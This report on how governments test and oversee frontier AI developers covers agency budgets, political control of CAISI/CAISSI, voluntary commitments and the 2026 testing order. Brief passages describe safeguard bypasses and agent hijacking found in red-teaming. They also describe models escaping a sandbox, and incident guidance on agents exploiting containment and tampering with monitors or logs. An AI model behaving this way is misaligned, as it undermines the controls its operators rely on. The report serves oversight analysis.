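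Secure rooms are the most practical of these, because they need rules and staff more than new inventions. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The enclave pilot ran PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, on Nvidia H100 chips. This setup would help when a regulator wants to keep its questions secret and the developer wants the same for its model. But Charnock and colleagues note that such tools probably have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations, and that enclaves require every party to be online at once.

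None of the access methods helps with a model that the regulator has never heard of. Compute accounting is meant to reveal such models by tracking what a company's chips do, to confirm that it used them as it said. The records would have to be very accurate, because a training run just large enough for California's law to apply would take up less than 6% of OpenAI's computing for a month. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, or about 52 million chip-days a month.

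An outsider's estimate can't detect a 6% discrepancy, because it would fall within Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total. The company's own records are more precise, but the regulator would have to trust them. Tamper-evident records, which the chips would produce and sign, are meant to remove the need for that trust.

Until such chips exist, suppliers' records are a partial substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so a regulator with the right legal powers could compare what they report with what their cloud companies billed them for. This would reveal chips that a developer had failed to report, but not how it had used the others.

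## Staff, money and independence of the public testing bodies

Comparing a developer's reports with its cloud bills takes accountants, lawyers and engineers. Public bodies compete with developers for a small pool of engineers and can usually offer them far less money. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gets $10 million a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, or about $10 million every 1 hour and 45 minutes.

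### Budgets, staff and pay

The CAISI figure comes from the Associated Press, which puts it at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. That ratio roughly fits UK AISI's own figure of £66 million (about $88 million) a year. The table also covers the other bodies and, as an example of a mature regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The British, European and NRC numbers are official figures from around 2025.

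| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | Small | Part of the Commerce Department. Tests by agreement |
| UK AISI | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | Part of the UK's science and technology department. Tests by agreement |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff | Part of the Commission, which can demand documents, test models and impose fines |
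| California | Part of two larger budgets | Shared with other work | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general sues |
| New York | Part of the Department of Financial Services' budget | New office | Can write rules. The attorney general sues |
| NRC | About $944 million | About 2,800 | Separate commission that licenses and inspects |

The NRC's budget comes to roughly $10 million for each of the about 95 operating power reactors it oversees. CAISI gets the same amount for the whole AI industry. The per-reactor figure is a little high, because the NRC's budget also covers regulating hospitals and other users of radioactive material. The NRC's funding is also steadier, since it recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates. New York's Department of Financial Services charges banks and insurers in a similar way. CAISI instead depends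 on what Congress and the Commerce Department give it each year.

Testing a model costs much less than training one, so a public body doesn't need to match a developer's budget. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit, which takes months, costs $1 million or more. At that price, CAISI could pay for at most ten a year and UK AISI for at most about 88, if they did nothing else. Ten audits might cover the main releases of the leading American developers, but would leave CAISI no money for testing Chinese models, developing new testing methods or investigating incidents.

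Pay is harder to fix, because civil service rules limit it even when an agency has money. Most US civil servants cannot earn a salary above about $200,000. In 2025, UK AISI advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $193,000 at the top of the range). OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the executive in charge of its dangerous-capability work, at $555,000 plus shares. The shares widen the gap further, because they may rise in value and a government cannot offer them.

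Testing bodies need their own computing power mainly when they want to retrain a model or study its activations without the developer watching, since routine tests can run on the developer's servers. UK AISI has priority access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. Even the whole machine would give it only about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025.

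The two state offices need less equipment because their work under SB 53 and the RAISE Act is mainly reading documents. But they still need expertise to read a safety framework critically. California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, has to judge from a company's summary whether an internal model is becoming dangerous.

### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI's troubles in 2026 had more to do with who controlled it than with its budget. Its mission had already changed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of its name and told it to promote American innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main work stayed largely the same, and that it would still test models and act as the industry's main contact in government.

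The centre, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also gained a task that fits awkwardly with testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In a NIST presentation in March 2026, the centre's chief of staff listed five priorities, two of which were about increasing the adoption of American AI at home and abroad.

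American nuclear regulation began with a similar conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In April, the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, but he held the job for only four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article, says only that the White House asked him to resign and that some officials thought the dispute was the reason.

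Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department and the White House science office, replaced him. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

In June, after Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The centre kept testing models and coordinating with other agencies, according to Hindustan Times.

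Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, gives a more drastic account in *What Should Be Done*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He writes that staff had "reportedly been on a stop-work order" for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos, and could not even talk to other agencies. He doesn't name a source. The two accounts conflict if they describe the same weeks, but they might not. The halt to publishing is better supported, because the Journal had several sources for it and Congress later asked about it.

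The halt was also only partial. On 17 July, the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Later that month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. A list of recent AI news on NIST's website in mid-November included no assessment of an American model, although the centre and UK AISI had published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024.

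Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Raman was still running NIST as well. In August, members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped.

The second name change, from CAISI to CAISSI, was mostly branding. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and at the end of September he told federal agencies to use his term (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

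On 12 October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department.

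An informal arrangement is harder for outsiders to check than a formal transfer. If Kratsios or Cairncross asked for changes to a test report, it might still be published under NIST's name with no mention of their involvement. Neither news report says this has happened.

CAISSI was still publishing some work, although the Associated Press also wrote that it had stopped publishing its research. By mid-November, it had published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. It wrote them with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But it had not resumed publishing assessments of American models. On 24 November, its home page still featured the July report on GLM-5.2 in its news.

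### How scarce expertise makes regulators dependent

The US car safety agency buys the cars for its crash ratings from ordinary dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturers' cooperation. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, can't buy an unreleased model, so it needs the developer's permission to test one and often the developer's help to get it working properly. The developer's engineers also know about failures that an outsider might take months to find.

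Companies supply some of the methods too. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that its partnerships with the US and British governments bring its technical expertise to their evaluation methods. In late 2025, UK AISI started a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint papers, some of it on how to monitor a model's chain of thought. UK AISI could hardly do this valuable work alone, but if the monitoring method has a weakness that DeepMind would rather not discuss, UK AISI's researchers will have to raise it with their DeepMind co-authors.

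A regulator can also come to share the companies' view of which problems matter. CAISI's stated mission is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers' own safety frameworks cover mostly the same risks. These are serious dangers, so the overlap may only mean that both sides are right to focus on them. But a regulator that took its list from the companies would probably be slow to examine something they had left out, such as how many employees can change an internal model's instructions.

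The incident practices show this influence in NIST's routine work. NIST got feedback on them from members of a consortium task group on monitoring and containing agents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intended the group for organisations that develop and test highly capable agents. NIST had good reason to include these organisations, because they have handled the incidents, but they also have an interest in keeping the practices voluntary and cheap to follow. More than 400 people from government, universities, civil society and industry attended the earlier workshop, but few of them had first-hand knowledge of how a developer's monitoring works.

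People move between government and AI developers in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic after she left. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ball went from the White House to OpenAI. If an agency refused to hire anyone from a frontier developer, it would exclude many of the people who know how these models are built. Banning its staff from ever joining a developer would make recruiting even harder.

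Hiring outside testers only partly reduces an agency's dependence on developers. In 2025, the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But a contractor that also tests models for developers needs to stay on good terms with them.

A shortage of expertise can make officials too strict as well as too lenient. Ball wrote in June that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any frontier AI experience. He argued that officials who don't know what a safe model looks like will refuse every request to release one. Ball works for OpenAI and has an interest in faster releases, but his argument is plausible because an official who approves a dangerous model will be blamed for the damage, while few people will notice the benefits lost to a delay.

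### What would count as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, because companies care intensely about the rules for their industry and the average voter barely notices them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for showing capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A critic has to say what the public interest requires, then show that policy has repeatedly departed from it in the industry's favour and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

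CAISI's record doesn't meet that standard. The missing assessments of American models benefit American developers, who avoid the bad publicity their Chinese competitors get. But the known order to stop publishing came from White House officials who wanted security agencies to have more say. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power and called for it to have more resources. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, which a department captured by the industry would be unlikely to do.

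OpenAI's support is still ambiguous, because a company might prefer a civilian tester it knows well to an intelligence agency that could delay its releases. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. Industry figures therefore took different sides in the argument over testing. The present evidence suggests that CAISI is under political control more than control by industry. This can be just as bad for the public, because an official who wants to avoid embarrassing the president may suppress the same findings as one who wants to please a company.

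Better evidence of capture would come from CAISSI's own files:

- drafts of test reports from before and after companies reviewed them
- tests that staff proposed and then dropped after a company objected
- differences in how officials treated similar failures at different companies
- job negotiations between staff and the companies they were testing

A congressional committee or the Commerce Department's inspector general could ask for these records. Journalists would have a harder time, since officials can withhold trade secrets and classified material.

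Job moves alone prove little, and research on them in other fields is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined law firms defending its targets had generally pursued tougher enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. AI testers could respond in either way, because finding a serious flaw in a model makes a tester more attractive to developers that want good testers but less attractive to those that want flaws kept quiet.

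### What money and standing can buy

UK AISI is the best evidence that a public body can overcome some of these problems. It has tested frontier models since November 2023 and recruited senior researchers despite the pay gap. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of results for the public. In July 2026, UK AISI also published a detailed account of its own agents' misconduct, an embarrassing failure it could have kept quiet.

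Money explains part of this. UK AISI also lets researchers compare several developers' unreleased models, which they can't easily do at a company. But it has no more legal independence than CAISI. The British government can change the institute's leadership or mission without passing a law, and in February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. UK AISI can publish freely as long as ministers allow it and developers keep giving it models.

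The EU has tried to get expertise without hiring all of it. Its AI Act created a scientific panel of 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can then investigate. Panel members don't depend on the AI Office for their careers, so officials would find it hard to silence them. But members can only raise an alert about a danger they know about, and they advise part-time. They can tell the AI Office what to test, but the testing takes months and other people have to do it.

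Defenders of moving CAISSI closer to the White House told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Test results have little value if the officials who decide on AI policy never read them, and those officials can easily ignore a small office deep inside the Commerce Department. If Kratsios and Cairncross rely on CAISSI's staff, the staff may have more influence than they did when they published reports.

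That influence would depend on the president's favour. Formal independence gives some protection, but less than it used to. The NRC's five commissioners have fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party, yet Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a reason. Still, a president has to remove an NRC commissioner openly, and the Senate must confirm a replacement. Burns was gone from CAISI after four days, and the White House didn't need the Senate's approval for that or for choosing a successor.

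## What voluntary agreements between governments and companies have changed

CAISI and UK AISI get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. In such agreements, a company gives a government access or makes promises, and it faces no legal penalty for refusing or leaving. Governments obtained broad promises from companies in 2023, then access to particular models. In September 2026, the US government obtained promises about controls inside the companies. These agreements have given officials some information they would otherwise have lacked, but it is less clear whether officials have gained any say over what companies do.

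### What companies did about their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but took no action on the commitments.

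The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

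The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The scores for individual promises are more revealing:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
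| Share non-public information with a government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies did best at reporting capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with a government, which they did under separate agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

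Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the individual scores, since eleven companies scored zero, three earned two of the three available points, and none earned all three.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got credit for working with child protection groups even though its encryption prevents the detection of some child abuse.

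The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody measured what the companies were doing beforehand. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, although both had over 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing any such agreement on what they did about each promise and whether it changed their practices.

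### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included American, Chinese, French and South Korean developers. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

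The Seoul promise is stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company sets its own limits and decides whether a model exceeds them. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. This appears to conflict with the Seoul promise, but the commitments gave governments no way to enforce that promise.

The Seoul commitments may have had more effect through later legislation. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, which was probably easier to require once the leading companies had written one.

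### Testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May 2026, the institute's successor, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). These also cover tests before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

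Companies have fixed flaws because of such tests. In September 2025, OpenAI described CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. The attack combined two previously unknown security flaws with a way to hijack the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reported the same month that the two institutes had found a way to disguise harmful requests, which led it to redesign its safeguards.

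The companies chose which findings to describe, so these cases are probably among the more successful ones. The companies and the institute also wanted the same thing, since no developer wants strangers taking over its customers' sessions. A finding that a company should not release a model at all would be harder to act on, because under a testing agreement the company could release the model anyway.

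### The June 2026 order and its secret framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can choose to do the following:

- Ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a status that depends on a classified test of its hacking abilities.
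- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- Work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributes the delay in signing that draft to industry pushback, including from David Sacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version.

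The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. They still don't cover most internal use. In the earlier example of a model that starts automating research in February 2027 and goes on sale in June, the government might first see it in May, after about three months of internal use.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the order builds significant government machinery even though participation is voluntary. If Congress later made testing compulsory, officials would already have a benchmark, a threshold and some experience of using them. But the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. It also points out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a new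 target for hackers.

Officials completed the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). They went through it with selected companies on 4 August. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), so outsiders know about it mostly from people briefed on those meetings.

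Accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describe a framework for closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials will share the review, and officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This gives testers a version close to the one customers will use, but a company that has announced a launch date has more to lose by changing the model.

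Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, leaves a larger gap. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that the framework therefore omits the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary framework could hardly force a Chinese developer to submit a model, but American developers of open models might have volunteered. Some of these American developers fear that customers will now prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

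During the 30-day review, the framework reportedly limits employees' access to the model and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Nolan takes these to be the developer's employees. If she is right, companies have agreed to restrict internal deployment, which would go further than any current US law. But the order also calls for protections against "insider risk" when the government receives a model, so the limits might apply mainly to government staff, and confirming either reading would require the framework's text.

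In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. The letter's lead authors were Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that there was still no public definition of a covered model and no established criteria for choosing trusted partners.

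The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which models the framework covers or what officials do when a model fails. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" out of public view. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he is right, because a company's freedom to refuse in practice may depend on details they haven't seen.

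### British and European access

UK AISI usually tests leading models before their release. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the developers are "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

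Kelly adds that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to UK AISI twice in a month. Neither company responded to Kelly before the article appeared, so the evidence for the request comes from Politico's sources.

UK AISI could still test the models after their release, as any customer can. But it would normally have to test them with the safeguards on, and any flaws it found could not be fixed before release. The request did not necessarily require either company to break an agreement, because UK AISI has no legal right to receive models by a particular date. The request did show that British testing depends on the consent of the US government as well as the developers.

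The US has a reasonable case for testing first, because its officials may want to know whether a model can attack American systems before they let another government study it. A short delay to the British test would do little harm if developers waited for the results before release. It does much more harm when they release on schedule and the test comes too late.

In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The Commission had also held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, would not say whether it had formally asked for access. The Commission had not yet decided which EU body would use OpenAI's model or how to protect it.

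At that point, UK AISI had tested Mythos without an AI law to require access, and the Commission had no access to the model despite the AI Act. The Commission's power to demand access to models on the EU market took effect in August, but the British government still has to ask companies for access. The Commission may still depend on voluntary offers like OpenAI's for models that companies haven't yet put on the market.

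### The October guidance on incidents

Cooperation with companies has also helped officials write better definitions. National Law Review (2026) details the ten incident practices that CAISSI and its partner agencies published on 16 October.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes cases where a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because the agent is then following an instruction. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

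SB 53 makes four kinds of incident reportable. Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer. The guidance requires neither harm nor deception, so the attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. OpenAI's discovery in May that models were reaching the internet from its sandbox would qualify at least as a near-miss. A report then could have given officials about six weeks' notice before the attack.

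Several practices address other failures of that summer. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their containment, and should prevent agents from interfering with monitors or logs. After an incident, developers should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, they should also make sure the recovery doesn't teach the model to hide similar behaviour.

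Under the guidance, developers should voluntarily share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, after making any reports the law requires. They should start or resume a run once their own leadership is satisfied with the risk, without needing an official's approval. A company could therefore follow all ten practices and still restart a run that CAISSI considered dangerous.

National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will use the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable behaviour. A company that ignored them and harmed someone might then find it harder to defend itself. That would be a real consequence of ignoring voluntary guidance, but it would come only after the harm, and only if the victim could find out what the company had done.

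### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits each company to four "layers" of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
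- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord's controls apply "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They therefore cover training, when most legal duties have not yet begun. None of the four layers involves reporting to the government; bad results go instead to the board, which already had the power to act on them.

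The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Trump called it "morally binding", but companies were already doing some of what it covers or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI, for example, already had a safety committee that could block a release. Companies that had no such committee or outside auditor probably need to change more to meet the Accord's terms.

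The Accord contained no deadlines until the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. The White House then announced these, according to CNA (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
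| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Companies that miss these dates face no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The "critical areas" that the controls must monitor are also not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). An auditor hired in December might therefore have no minimum standard to check the company against in its first month, though it could help improve the standard during that time if the company wanted its advice.

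The deadlines still make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. By February, a journalist will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor and the date of its committee's meeting, but it will be much harder to learn whether the auditor found anything.

### Information or authority

The table compares the agreements on their own terms. Governments also have legal powers outside them.

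| Agreement | What companies give | What government can do about a bad result | What the public sees | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Promises on testing, security and reporting | Complain | Reports the companies write | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A safety framework and a promise to stop at limits they set | Complain | The framework, without sensitive details | Bad publicity |
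| US and UK testing agreements | Early access to models | Advise the company | Some test reports | Loss of expert testing and goodwill |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days' access to covered models | Advise the company, as far as outsiders know | Neither the framework nor the benchmark | Loss of goodwill, and perhaps of help in choosing partners |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls, an auditor and board oversight | Complain, if it finds out | The text and deadlines | A public break with the president |

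A company takes a greater legal risk by falsely claiming to keep a public promise than by openly withdrawing it. The FTC and state attorneys general can sue over misleading statements, as California has done with OpenAI. This risk encourages companies to be honest about what they do, but also gives their lawyers a reason to keep future promises vague.

On paper, these agreements have given governments more information but no new power to make decisions. The June order, by its own terms, does not create a licensing power, and the October guidance leaves decisions about restarts to the developer. Testing bodies have learned a lot about some models, but the public sees only part of it, and testers can lose access quickly, as UK AISI found in September.

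The clearest exception is the government's influence over who gets early access to a model. Under the June order, companies and officials choose trusted partners together. The request about UK AISI went further, because it affected which foreign government could examine an American model. Neither the order nor the request requires the government to judge whether a model is safe. Officials could end up with considerable influence over who uses a model first but almost none over whether the company runs it internally.

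Companies may also agree to a request because they fear the consequences of refusing. The government that asks for cooperation also had Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model, so "voluntary" may overstate how free a company feels. An agreement can therefore give officials more influence than its text suggests, but they can use that influence for political ends as easily as for safety.

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that the realistic alternative in Washington was usually no agreement. The administration wrote its testing framework in two months, while Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. A company may also be more candid with a tester that can't punish it. For example, OpenAI might have shown CAISI less if CAISI could have blocked ChatGPT Agent.

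The main danger is that temporary voluntary agreements become a substitute for law. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation arrived, but three years later it still hasn't arrived at the federal level. The Accord likewise says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. The administration's task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the Accord's deadlines. The task force could use the companies' record to argue for legislation, but so far the companies have promised to show their audit results only to their own boards.

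## How governments have influenced releases without a licensing law

No US law requires a licence to release an AI model, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw one within hours. It used export controls, which Congress designed mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. These two cases are the strongest evidence that governments can influence release decisions. In April, Just Security had argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from widely releasing Mythos Preview, an older model.

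### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for public use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

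Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters article in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and had disabled both models for everyone by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But trying to block only foreigners would have risked those penalties if Anthropic had missed some.

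The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings on to officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, would not confirm that when he testified to Congress in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

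The accounts also differ on how much the government explained. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. This is compatible with Reuters' account, since Lutnick could have named a general danger without describing the technique that worried him.

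Anthropic also disputed that the danger was serious. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected hardly anyone, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government published no analysis to compare it with.

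A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government changed its mind within three days of the launch.

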